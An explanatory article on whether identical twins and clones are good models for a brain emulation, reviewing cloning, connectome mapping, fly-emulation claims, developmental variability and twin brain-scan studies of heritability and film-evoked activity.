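# Identical twins and clones as models for what a brain emulation would experience

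## What are a twin, a clone and a brain emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Nobody has made one of a human brain. People often explain what an emulation would be like by describing it as an identical twin or a clone of the person. The comparison is appealing because twins are the nearest thing in nature to a duplicated human being, but it involves assumptions about how alike the emulation and the person would be, and whether they would be two people at all.

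The *original* is the biological person whose brain is scanned. A *copy* is an emulation made from a scan of the original or from another emulation.

### Twins and clones

Identical (monozygotic) twins come from one fertilised egg, which grows into an embryo that splits into two, and each part develops into a complete child. Fraternal twins come from two eggs. Jin, Han and Zenker (2024), in *Cellular mechanisms of monozygotic twinning*, put the natural rate of identical twinning at about 0.4%, against 0.72% to 5% in various studies of assisted reproduction. Many of the clues to how the split happens come from fertility clinics, where doctors can watch embryos before they implant. A few days after fertilisation, the embryo is a hollow ball containing a clump of cells that will grow into the fetus. If those cells hold together only loosely, the fluid filling the ball can push them into two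 groups. Squeezing through a small hole in the egg's outer coat as the embryo hatches can also separate them. The exact cause is still not fully understood, but the split happens before the brain forms.

The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Cloning Fact Sheet* describes how researchers clone an adult mammal. They take a body cell, such as a skin cell, from the animal. They also remove an egg cell's nucleus, the compartment that holds most of its DNA. Then they either inject the body cell's nucleus into the emptied egg with a needle or use an electric current to fuse the whole body cell with the egg. The egg develops into an early embryo in the laboratory, and an adult female carries it to birth. Dolly the sheep was cloned from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe and was the only live birth from 277 cloned embryos.

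The institute calls identical twins "natural clones", and genetically the two cases are close. But a clone is younger than its donor, by more than six years in Dolly's case, and usually grows in a different womb. Its genes can also differ slightly. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a few genes of their own, and they come from the egg. If the egg is from an unrelated animal, the clone's mitochondrial genes differ somewhat from the donor's, according to the National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002). Identical twins do not have this difference because they come from the same egg.

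A clone may not look like its donor, even though the two have the same nuclear genes. The first cloned cat, Cc, had a very different coat from the calico cat she was cloned from. Female cats have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, seemingly at random. In calico cats, the pattern of switching determines the pattern of the fur. A clone also has to grow its own brain and starts with none of the donor's memories, including when owners clone a dead pet in the hope of getting it back.

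### Scanning and running a brain

Unlike a twin or a clone, an emulation would begin with a finished adult brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as its target when it gets the same inputs. An *emulation* also reproduces the internal causes and effects that lead to those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the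 memory trace or report that there was none.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a two-stage method for measuring that state. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of as many of its neurons as they can, and may switch some on or off to see what the others do. After it dies, they fix the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images every section. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, and how strongly.

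To turn a connectome into a running simulation, modellers have to write equations for each neuron. These can describe a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or include individual types of ion channel. Modellers use recordings from the living brain to set the numbers in the equations. Electron microscopy is less useful for this because it captures little about the receptors and channels that determine how strongly one cell affects another. An alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can make out the synapses, and keeps molecular labels in place. Once the model runs, researchers can check it against recordings they did not use to build it, or connect it to a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

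This kind of scan destroys the brain, so the original is dead before the copy first runs. To get a pair at all like twins, one needs either two copies from the same scan or a scan that the original survives.

Functional MRI and EEG can scan a brain without damaging it. Functional MRI follows blood flow and EEG picks up electrical activity through the scalp, but neither can resolve single neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge them too coarse for emulation. Max Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan could not show individual connections, so the wiring was an educated guess, with an average of 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few. The model ran at 1/120th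 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The scan did not harm the author, but without the actual connections the model could not have held his or her memories.

Better software might close some of the gap. A group at Stanford University proposes that a model forced to match both the best non-invasive recordings and detailed behaviour could recover brain activity in finer detail than the recordings contain, comparable to what implanted instruments pick up. This is a hypothesis about activity, and an emulation would also need the brain's wiring. For now, emulation that the original survives, able to meet the copy, exists only in thought experiments.

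### How far emulation has come

No existing model is a complete emulation of any animal. Schons would require at least a wiring diagram, some of the brain's other cells and its hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with use. He knows of no model that has all of these. These figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show how quickly the raw data become scarcer as brains get larger.

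| Animal | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Neurons recorded at once in the living animal |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system, about ten datasets | About half |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain, male and female | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every spike |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million |
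| Human | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small volumes, in patients |

In the human sample, people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain at a similar resolution would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Schons still finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within a few decades.

The boldest claim so far came in March 2026, when Michael Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had produced "a real uploaded animal". He reported 91% "behavior accuracy" but did not explain how it was measured, and he added that the uploaded fly could not form long-term memories.

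The technical account that followed two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team combined parts that other groups had published. The brain is a model of about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome, with each neuron simplified to a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The body is a physics model with 87 joints. In each 15-millisecond cycle, events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activate the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body (a real fly has more than a thousand) and translates their activity into turning, moving forward, grooming or feeding. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.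 The model has almost none of a real fly's hunger, learning or hormones. It includes a visual system, but the team calls that system's activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

The walking in the video is not much evidence that the brain is faithful, because separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly body, trained the link between them, and got the fly to walk. A simulated body can therefore move convincingly with the wrong brain, though the parallel is not exact because Eon chose many of its own links by hand. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, acknowledged to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown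 copy of a fly".

The brain model by itself is better supported. In 2024 Shiu and others stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons and found activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent at the time.

By September 2026 hobbyists were using a larger map, covering over 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, to play video games. Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers guess or fit these values.

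### Digital twins are something else

Shiu suggested that "digital twin" might be a better name for the fly. The phrase comes from engineering, but it is likely to confuse anyone thinking of biological twins. In November 2026 Stanford launched a project to build what The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) called a digital twin of the human brain. The plan is to train one AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people, so the model would not be a copy of any one person's brain. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the aim as "a predictive model of the human brain" that could forecast how a brain will respond to a sight, a task or a treatment.

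Some researchers use the term more strictly. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* requires a digital twin brain to represent one specific person and to be updated with new measurements of that person's brain. This is closer to an emulation, but it is still an odd sort of twin, because biological twins develop independently after they separate, while a digital twin that diverged from its original would no longer serve its purpose.

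### Two senses of "identical"

Two new mugs from the same production line may match in every detail. Philosophers call this *qualitative identity*. They are still two objects, so one can break while the other stays whole. *Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, as the mug in your cupboard is the mug you bought five years ago, even if the handle has since come off. Identical twins are identical only in the qualitative sense, and only roughly.

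In *What Are Mindclones?*, the writer Martine Rothblatt calls a "mindclone", her word for a software version of a person's mind, that person's "doppelganger, or mental twin". But she goes well beyond the comparison with twins, because she holds that the person and the mindclone are a single identity in two places, much as a voice can be in two places by telephone. She expects the two to synchronise their memories most of the time, but thinks they would still be the same person even if they stopped, lived apart for years and became very different. She is therefore claiming numerical identity, which does not depend on the two staying alike. One reader objected that two identical products from a production line are still two things.

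In *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?*, Rothblatt (2011) also uses twins to argue that a mindclone need not match its original in every memory. Identical twins, she notes, differ in many small bodily ways and still feel that they are twins. This is a reasonable point about likeness, but it doesn't support the claim that a mindclone and its original are one person, since twins are two people.

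A mindclone would not necessarily be an emulation, either. Rothblatt would build it from a "mindfile", a store of recordings and other digital traces of a person's life, which is like the diary but with much more in it. Her software would even estimate how fast someone forgets sports scores from how they talk about them.

Andregg, who wants to scan brains, writes that a good upload "should feel like you". The phrase can mean several things. It may mean that the emulation has experiences at all, and doesn't just compute the right behaviour. Andregg admits that nobody knows this even for his fly, while Mineault is sure that virtual fly brains are not conscious. If a human emulation would feel something, one can ask what its experience would be like and how closely it would resemble the original's. Studies of real twins and clones can help with this question because they show how much likeness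 shared genes can produce. A further question is whose experience it would be. Even if coffee tasted exactly the same to the emulation as to the original, that wouldn't settle whether they were one person or two.

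## How alike are the brains of identical twins and clones?

Identical twins start with the same genes and usually share a womb and a home, but their brains still differ. Studies of twins, clones and inbred animals suggest that genes determine the overall plan of a brain and its stronger connections, while chance and experience determine much of the rest. Growing a new person from someone's DNA would therefore probably reproduce that person's brain less closely than scanning it would.

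### Mutations and marks on the DNA

Even the genes of identical twins do not match perfectly. Cells occasionally make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and a mistake from around the time the embryo splits can end up in only one twin. *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* (2021) compared 381 pairs and found that twins differ by an average of 5.2 of these early mutations, out of about three billion letters of DNA. In about 15% of pairs, one twin had a substantial number that the other lacked. This can happen when a twin grows from one cell lineage in the early embryo rather than several, because any mutation in the founding cell is then present throughout that twin's body.

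Of the same pairs, 38 showed no differences and 39 showed more than 100, according to Discover Magazine's *Identical twins just how genetically alike are they*. The larger counts must include later mutations, because 39 pairs with more than 100 differences each would alone push the average above ten.

Few of the genetic differences between identical twins seem likely to matter much. In *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins*, Yamamoto, Lee and colleagues (2024) sequenced DNA from the blood of 30 pairs of healthy adult twins. In the 23 pairs with the cleanest data, they found an average of 86 differences per pair, mostly in DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Direct sequencing confirmed only one mutation that changed a protein, in a gene with no known link to inherited disease.

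A blood test would miss most of the mutations in the brain. The cells that produce neurons have already picked up 200 to 400 mutations by the twentieth week of pregnancy (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024, *What makes each of us unique?*), and neurons keep gaining them after they stop dividing. Some of these mutations cause malformations of the cortex.

Cells also attach chemical tags to their DNA that help turn genes on or off without changing the sequence. The best known kind of tagging is methylation. In a 2013 mouse study, Julia Freund and her colleagues cite evidence that the tags of human identical twins grow less alike between young adulthood and old age, and that this contributes to the growing differences between the twins. *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, from Science in the Classroom, reprints the study with notes.

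Twins can differ greatly without any visible genetic cause. In *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome*, Buchert, Schenk and colleagues (2022) studied five pairs in which only one sister was born without a properly formed uterus. They sequenced blood from both sisters and, in four of the pairs, tissue from the affected organ. They found no clear genetic difference that would explain why only one sister had the condition.

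### How chance wires a fly

*Developmental noise* means chance events during growth that make genetically identical animals differ even in the same environment. A young neuron finds cells to connect with by extending and withdrawing thin projections and by exchanging signals with the cells around it. Small random differences in these encounters can determine where it connects.

The best demonstration comes from the fruit fly. In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (2020), Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues studied the dorsal cluster neurons, a group of cells on each side of the fly's visual system. Each cell sends a long fibre to the opposite side of the brain, where it ends in one of two regions, the medulla or the lobula. The region depends on a kind of competition between neighbouring cells. A cell that happens to get slightly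 ahead sends out signals that hold its neighbours back, so a small random advantage becomes a permanent difference in wiring. The number of these neurons ranged from 22 to 68 between flies, with 6 to 23 reaching the medulla, and the left and right sides of the same brain often differed.

To find out whether this affects behaviour, the researchers put single flies on a platform between two black stripes, with water to stop them reaching either one. The flies walk back and forth between the stripes. Some keep to a narrow, straight path and others wander widely, and each fly kept its own style when retested on later days. The researchers then examined the brains and found that the more the wiring into the medulla differed between left and right, the straighter the fly had walked. The correlation was about 0.67, so this one feature of the wiring accounted for a little under half of the variation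 between flies.

To test whether the anatomy caused the behavior, the team silenced the dorsal cluster neurons, and the link between anatomy and walking disappeared. Making the circuit more lopsided improved the flies' steering.

The differences were not inherited. When the researchers mated the flies that walked straightest with each other, and did the same with those that wandered most widely, both sets of offspring showed the full range of walking styles. Flies within two highly inbred strains also varied at least as much as ordinary flies. Bassem Hassan, who led the work, says in the Paris Brain Institute's *Emergence of behavioral individuality in the fly’s brain* (2020) that it was the first time anyone had traced an element of an animal's personality to a distinct origin in the brain.

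Werkhoven, Bravin and colleagues (2021), in *The structure of behavioral variation within a genotype*, measured many behaviors besides walking straight towards a stripe. Their flies were nearly *isogenic*, meaning that they had the same genome apart from new mutations, with only about 75 single-letter differences across the whole population. Over 13 days, the flies went through tests of walking, turning, and responses to light and smell, which gave up to 121 measures for each fly. Each fly's main measures stayed consistent from day to day. Most habits varied independently, so one habit was usually little help in predicting another. Chance had made the flies differ in many unrelated ways, not just in how active they were.

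### Counting the connections that differ

Behaviour is an indirect measure of how alike two brains are. Researchers can compare neurons directly in the roundworm *C. elegans*, because each worm has almost the same set of neurons and they can match every neuron with its counterpart in another worm.

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, raised isogenic worms in the same conditions, froze eight of them at ages from hatching to adulthood, and mapped their brains with an electron microscope. The positions and shapes of the nerve fibres, and which neurons touched which, were very similar in all eight. But about 43% of the connections in the adult brain were present in some worms and absent in others, with no consistent trend by age. Another 14% or so changed consistently with age across the worms.

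The variable connections were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses against 6.6 for the stable ones, and made up only 16% of all synapses. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least. The outputs of modulatory neurons, which release chemicals that spread to many cells at once, varied most, perhaps because their synapses don't need to be placed as precisely. Witvliet and colleagues checked whether people tracing the images had mistaken chance contacts for synapses, and concluded that this did not explain the variation. Still, only two of the eight worms were adults, so the study did not compare a large set of same-age siblings.

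*Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* (Cook, Kalinski and colleagues, 2025) compared ten *C. elegans* brains with two from *Pristionchus pacificus*, a predatory worm whose lineage split from that of *C. elegans* at least 100 million years ago. Pairs of neurons were often neighbours in every adult brain but were rarely connected in every one. Still, 88% of the neuron types had at least one connection that appeared in all twelve animals. Some of the worm's wiring has therefore lasted through at least 100 million years of evolution, even though other connections vary between worms with the same genes.

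Leao and colleagues describe a similar division in experiments from the 1970s on grasshoppers, which can produce clonal offspring without mating. The experiments examined a group of large neurons that serve the insect's three small extra eyes. Genes largely determined how many of these neurons there were and whether they formed synapses with their targets, but not how many synapses they formed. The positions of the cells also varied by several hundred micrometres.

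In flies, researchers can also compare the left and right halves of a single brain. The halves share a genome, an egg, a diet and a whole life, which is more than any pair of twins can share. According to *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, about 60% of the connections between cell types on one side also appeared on the other, only slightly more than the 53% that also appeared in a second fly. As in the worm, strong connections were much more consistent, and those with more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. One fly also had about a third more Kenyon cells, which are essential for storing memories, than the other.

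Sometimes a whole neuron is missing. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* describes a visual neuron that a female fly had on both sides of her brain but a male had on only one. The researchers think this was an error in development and estimate that such errors affect fewer than 1% of the neurons on each side of the brain.

Some of the apparent variation in flies comes from the mapping, because software misses some synapses and detects others that aren't there. About 65% of the variation in connection strength between the two halves of the fly brain fell within the range that such errors alone could produce. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) tested the effect of mapping methods on the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. When they changed only the method of detecting synapses in one fly's brain,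 the wiring map shifted, on their main measure, about 80% as far as the smallest difference between two flies. Percentages of shared connections are therefore rough, and probably make brains look less alike than they are.

It is also hard to say how much a given difference in wiring matters. Yad and Nabila trained computer models on each version of the circuit to remember a heading. The models were accurate to within about 1.6°, but changing the strength of every connection by just 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. Living flies keep track of their heading with wiring that varies far more. Their brains presumably compensate with other adjustments, in which case two brains can be wired differently and still do the same job.

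### Forty mice in one enclosure

Experience makes genetically identical animals differ further. Freund and her colleagues put 40 inbred female mice, four weeks old, into one large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio chip, and 20 antennas tracked its movements for three months. New mutations account for only about 8 to 12 single-letter differences in the DNA of such mice.

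The researchers used *roaming entropy* to measure how widely each mouse explored. If *p* is the probability of finding the mouse at a particular antenna, roaming entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the antennas. It is low for a mouse that keeps to a few spots, even if it runs around a lot there, and high for one that spreads its time evenly over the enclosure. The team calculated it for four successive periods and kept a running total for each mouse.

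The variance of that total between mice grew 22-fold from the first period to the last. It would have grown 16-fold even if every mouse had repeated its first-period behaviour three more times, because each difference in the totals would have quadrupled. Better evidence that the mice developed new differences is that their roaming at the start did not reliably predict how quickly their totals rose afterwards.

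At the end, the team counted new neurons in the hippocampus, a region that supports learning and memory. Mice that had explored more widely had grown more of them. The correlation was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The total amount of movement had no significant link with new neurons. Freund and her colleagues interpret this as experience shaping the brain, but having more new neurons might also lead a mouse to explore more.

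In *Experience Leads to the Growth of New Brain Cells* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2013), principal investigator Gerd Kempermann says the enclosure was so rich that each mouse gathered its own experiences. He assumes the result applies to people, because adult humans also grow new neurons in the hippocampus, although researchers have long argued about how many. Twins in one household must also have different experiences. They may have the same parents and school, but they sit in different seats, catch different illnesses and make different friends.

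Individual differences can also appear before experiences have had much time to diverge. Leao and colleagues cite a study of the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning itself. The fish already behaved differently from one another on the first day after hatching, and the differences grew over the next 70 days.

### Why clones share less than twins

Developmental noise and experience affect clones as well as twins, but a clone can also differ from its donor because it came from a different egg, grew in a different womb and was born at a different time. Its DNA comes from a body cell that may have collected mutations over the donor's life, and the chemical tags on that DNA suit, for example, a skin cell rather than an embryo. The egg has to reset these tags, and if it does so incompletely, some genes stay off when they should be on, or the reverse.

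In *Insights from one thousand cloned dogs* (2022), Olsson, Jeong and colleagues report on the more than 1,000 dogs they cloned, the largest set of examples. Mixed-breed dogs supplied the eggs and carried the puppies, whatever the breed of the dog being cloned. The clones sometimes differed visibly from the original and from each other. Some had eyes of two different colours, and some were born with a cleft palate when cloned littermates, which shared the same womb and genome, were not.

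In ten breeds, some puppies cloned from male donors developed as females. The team examined German Shepherds among these clones and found that they had *SRY*, the gene that normally starts male development, with its sequence unchanged. But the gene was unusually heavily methylated, which reduced its activity. When the team treated the donor's cells with a drug that reduces methylation, fewer of the clones changed sex. This is an extreme example of how the same DNA sequence can lead to different bodies. The cloning procedure may be partly responsible, so not every difference between a clone and its donor shows that genes control development weakly.

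Olsson and colleagues report on looks and health, not on behaviour. *Detour test performance of cloned minipigs from three different clone populations* (Paganelli, Felici and colleagues, 2023) describes conflicting findings on the behaviour of cloned animals. Some work on dogs found that clones behaved alike. Studies of pigs found no difference between the behaviour patterns of clones and ordinary animals. Cloned heifers interacted more with each other than ordinary heifers did, but their behaviour was just as varied. These studies measured different things in different species, so they may not contradict one another.

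Paganelli and colleagues tested 12 two-year-old minipigs cloned from three donors. A pig began eating from a bowl behind a low wall, and the experimenter pulled the bowl through a gap to the other side, so that the pig had to walk round to reach it. Each pig faced up to 45 trials with three shapes of barrier. The average speed differed between the three groups of clones, as one would expect if genes matter. Speed also differed within groups, with three of the six clones from one donor and one of the four from another consistently faster than their fellow clones. The differences were small, and a typical detour took seven to nine seconds.

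The pigs were all much alike in their choice of route. Most settled on one way round and stuck to it even when the other was shorter. Other species do this too, so the likeness probably has little to do with cloning. The experiment had no ordinary pigs for comparison, so it can show only that clones may differ in this way, not whether they differ less than unrelated pigs would.

### Scans of human twins

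Evidence about the brains of human twins comes mainly from scans. Researchers usually report it as *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences. The classic method compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the method puts the extra resemblance down to genes:

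heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlation for brain volume were 0.85 in identical twins and 0.50 in fraternal twins, for example, the heritability would be 70%.

Heritability can give an idea of how far apart twins' brains are, though a heritability of 70% does not mean they are 70% the same. In the simplest version of the model, the correlation between identical twins is at least as high as the heritability. For a correlation *r*, the typical gap between twins is √(1 − *r*) times that between two unrelated people. The table applies this formula to figures that Leao and colleagues quote from a meta-analysis of twin scans.

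| Measure | Heritability | Gap between identical twins, as a share of the gap between unrelated people |
|---|---|---|
| Total brain volume | 82% | At most 42% |
| Volume of grey matter | 67% | At most 57% |
| Thickness of the cortex, left frontal lobe | 76% | At most 49% |
| Thickness of the cortex, right medial frontal gyrus | 36% | At most 80% |

Identical twins clearly have brains of similar size, but the thickness of some patches of their cortex may differ almost as much as between strangers, although part of that difference will be error in the scans. Differences between the left and right sides of the brain also seem to depend less on genes. Leao and colleagues report heritabilities of 37% and 20% for this asymmetry in two bundles of nerve fibres. Growing up together seems to add little to twins' similarity, since twins raised apart are very similar to twins raised together.

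Because such scans cannot show single neurons, two brains could match at every point and still have quite different connections.

### From worms and flies to people

Gerit Linneweber, the first author of the fly study, argues in TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different* that chance probably shapes human individuality too, because human brains develop by the same cellular mechanisms and also vary in form. The argument seems right, but it gives no reason to expect the same percentages in humans. Leao and colleagues write that applying the detailed findings to mammals is still "mostly a matter of speculation".

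The worm's 43% is hard to translate to humans because each worm neuron has a name and a counterpart in every other worm, whereas a neuron in the human cortex has no single counterpart in a twin's. We can ask whether twins have similar types of cell, in similar numbers, connected in similar proportions, but it may not make sense to ask whether they share a particular connection. The fine wiring of human twins is likely to be less alike than that of isogenic worms, both for this reason and because people spend decades learning. However, many neurons in a large brain do similar work, so random differences between single connections may partly cancel out and affect behaviour less than they do in a fly.

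Human twins' brains can't yet be compared synapse by synapse, so Leao and colleagues suggest studying the nine-banded armadillo. Its fertilised egg always splits into four, and the identical quadruplets grow on a single placenta, which makes their early surroundings about as uniform as a mammal's can be. Comparing their brains cell by cell would show how much variation remains when genes and womb are the same. Raising some of the four apart would show what variation life after birth adds.

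## Do identical twins have the same experiences?

The claim that identical twins have the same experiences could mean that their experiences are very alike, as those of two friends watching a film together may be, or that a single experience belongs to both of them. Ordinary twins have separate brains, so there is little reason to believe that they share a single experience, though conjoined twins with linked brains are a harder case. Researchers can at least partly test whether twins' experiences are alike. Twins' experiences are more alike than those of strangers, but a person tested on two different days matches themselves much more closely than they match their twin.

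### Watching films in a scanner

*Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* (Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) compared the brain activity of twins who had watched the same films. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study, and covered 178 healthy adults aged 22 to 36, including 51 pairs of identical twins and 34 pairs of fraternal twins. On two days, the participants watched clips from independent and Hollywood films in a powerful functional MRI scanner. The researchers cut the rest periods and the first 20 seconds of each clip, which left about 47 minutes of film.

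The scanner measured the whole brain once a second. The team divided the cortex into 400 patches and used the measurements to produce a curve for each patch over the course of the film. They then correlated the curve for each patch in one person with the curve for the same patch in another person. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two curves moved together perfectly, and 0 that they showed no tendency to move together. For comparison, they did the same with 690 pairs of unrelated people of the same age and gender.

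Identical twins' curves were 59% more similar than those of unrelated pairs and 24% more similar than those of fraternal twins. Fraternal twins' curves were 29% more similar than those of unrelated pairs. The differences between the three groups were small in patches that hardly responded to the films and in patches that responded much the same way in everyone.

Yet the average heritability of these curves was only 0.064 on the first day and 0.068 on the second, meaning that 6 or 7% of the variation between people was associated with genetic differences. Heritability was statistically significant in 99% of the patches on both days, and it was high or low in the same parts of the cortex each time. Even in the most heritable patches, it did not exceed about 0.25.

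It may seem odd that the same data can give both 59% and 7%. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the curves of two strangers correlate at 0.10. If identical twins are 59% more similar, their curves correlate at about 0.16. The most that the twins could have gained over the strangers is 0.90, and they gained 0.06:

(0.16 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.07

The actual model is more elaborate, because it uses every pair of participants at once and adjusts for age, gender and head movement. But a 59% increase in a small correlation is still small in absolute terms.

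### Why the heritability is so low

Each point on one of these curves is a single measurement of one patch of cortex at one moment. It includes noise from the scanner and presumably also the effects of an itch or a stray thought. These influences make people's curves differ but have little to do with their genes.

Heritability rises when researchers average such accidents out. Gruskin and colleagues also measured how strongly the activity of each pair of patches rose and fell together over a whole session. This gives each person a profile of connections, in which each number summarises many minutes of scanning, and they calculated each patch's *neural timescale*, roughly how long its activity takes to stop resembling its earlier activity. The heritability of these measures differed greatly, even though they all came from the same people watching the same films.

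| Measure | Heritability, day 1 | Heritability, day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment-to-moment activity, average over patches | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| Profile of connections between patches | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Neural timescale, averaged over the cortex | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pattern of timescales from patch to patch | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The jump from 0.38 to 0.75 suggests that these figures are imprecise. A trait that consists of one number per person needs a much larger sample than 178 people.

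Other twin scans also give higher heritability estimates than the film curves. Park, Chilver and colleagues (2024), in *Heritability of cognitive and emotion processing during functional MRI*, scanned Australian twins, up to 226 of them per task, while they looked at emotional faces or did tests of memory and attention. Where brain activity was heritable, the estimates for whole networks ranged from 23% to 34%. Here too, the researchers reduced a network's response to a task to a few numbers per person, so the two studies don't show that genes matter four or five times as much for a memory test as for a film.

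### Why heritability is not the share that twins have in common

Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so it leaves out anything everyone has in common. A heritability of 0.07 therefore doesn't mean that twins share only 7% of their experience of a film. Genes build human eyes, for example, but the heritability of the number of eyes is close to zero, because nearly everyone has two and most people with fewer have lost one through injury or illness. In the film study, people's auditory cortex responded very similarly to the soundtrack, and its activity was less heritable than the researchers expected from that similarity. Twins may well hear a film in almost the same way, but if so, strangers do too, and a heritability estimate won't reflect what they all share.

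Heritability also depends on the population. Suppose genes contribute 4 units of variance to some trait and everything else contributes another 4, so heritability is 50%. If everyone then went to the same school and ate the same food, and everything else contributed only 2 units, heritability would rise to 67% without any change in people's genes. Gruskin and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply to other groups, since almost 90% of participants were white and none was older than 36.

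Twins' experiences are also harder to compare than their brain volumes, because experience has no agreed unit. We can measure the difference in volume in cubic centimetres, but it isn't clear what it would mean for two people to share 60% of what it is like to watch a film.

### From brain activity to experience

The film study compared the twins' brain activity but did not collect reports of what they had thought or felt. If experience depends on the brain, more similar activity is some evidence of more similar experience, but the activity could be similar without the experiences being similar, or vice versa.

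Some of the twins' similarity may have been in features of the brain that don't affect experience. Two people can process a scene in the same way but a few millimetres apart on the cortex, and they would then look different in a patch-by-patch comparison. The team corrected for this with *hyperalignment*, which rearranges each person's map of the cortex so that points that respond alike line up. They worked out the rearrangement from one day's scans and applied it to the other's. Heritability of the activity curves fell by between a quarter and a third. So a good part of the identical twins' similarity on this measure came from the layout of the cortex, and it is hard to see why a shared layout would make a film feel the same.

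The timescales matter for a similar reason. Slow, smooth curves tend to correlate more strongly with one another than jagged ones, and pairs of people with long timescales had more similar activity whether or not they were related. Adjusting for timescale lowered the heritability by 20 to 30% in parts of the cortex that deal with speech. Some of this reduction overlaps with the effect of layout, so the two can't be added together.

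Twins may also look at the same things. Where people look in a complicated scene is partly heritable, and two people who both watch the villain's hands in a film will receive more similar images than two who don't. This would make the twins' experiences more alike, but the similarity would come from where they look and might reveal little about how they see.

The most interesting result is that slow changes in activity, over roughly one to four minutes, had a heritability more than 50% higher than that of the unfiltered curves. The increase was greatest in regions far removed from sensory processing. Earlier research has linked these regions and slow rhythms to following a plot and understanding characters. The extra similarity between twins, compared with strangers, might therefore be greater in how they interpret a film than in how they see and hear it. The researchers are cautious about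 this interpretation because a region can take part in many mental processes, and they can't tell from its activity which one is occurring.

There is also direct evidence that brains can respond alike without any matching experience. In one of Park and colleagues' tasks, people did not consciously see the faces they were shown. The response to sad faces in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, had a heritability of 33 to 34%, though the twins did not have the experience of seeing a sad face.

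Likeness in a scan can also hide differences in experience, because functional MRI cannot resolve single neurons.

### How alike is a person to himself?

People who compare an emulation to a twin usually mean that it would be very like the original. Nobody reacts in exactly the same way twice, so a fairer standard than a perfect match is how closely the original matches himself on another occasion. If a copy's responses differed from the original's no more than his own vary between occasions, no test that compares responses could tell the two apart.

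Lu, Hung and colleagues (2016), in *Influences of High-Level Features, Gaze, and Scene Transitions*, measured this kind of self-similarity by showing people the same five-and-a-half-minute clip of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, silent and in black and white, in two separate scans. In the nine people who watched freely both times, activity across almost the whole visual cortex followed a similar course on both viewings. Activity was more similar between one person's two viewings than between two different people's viewings.

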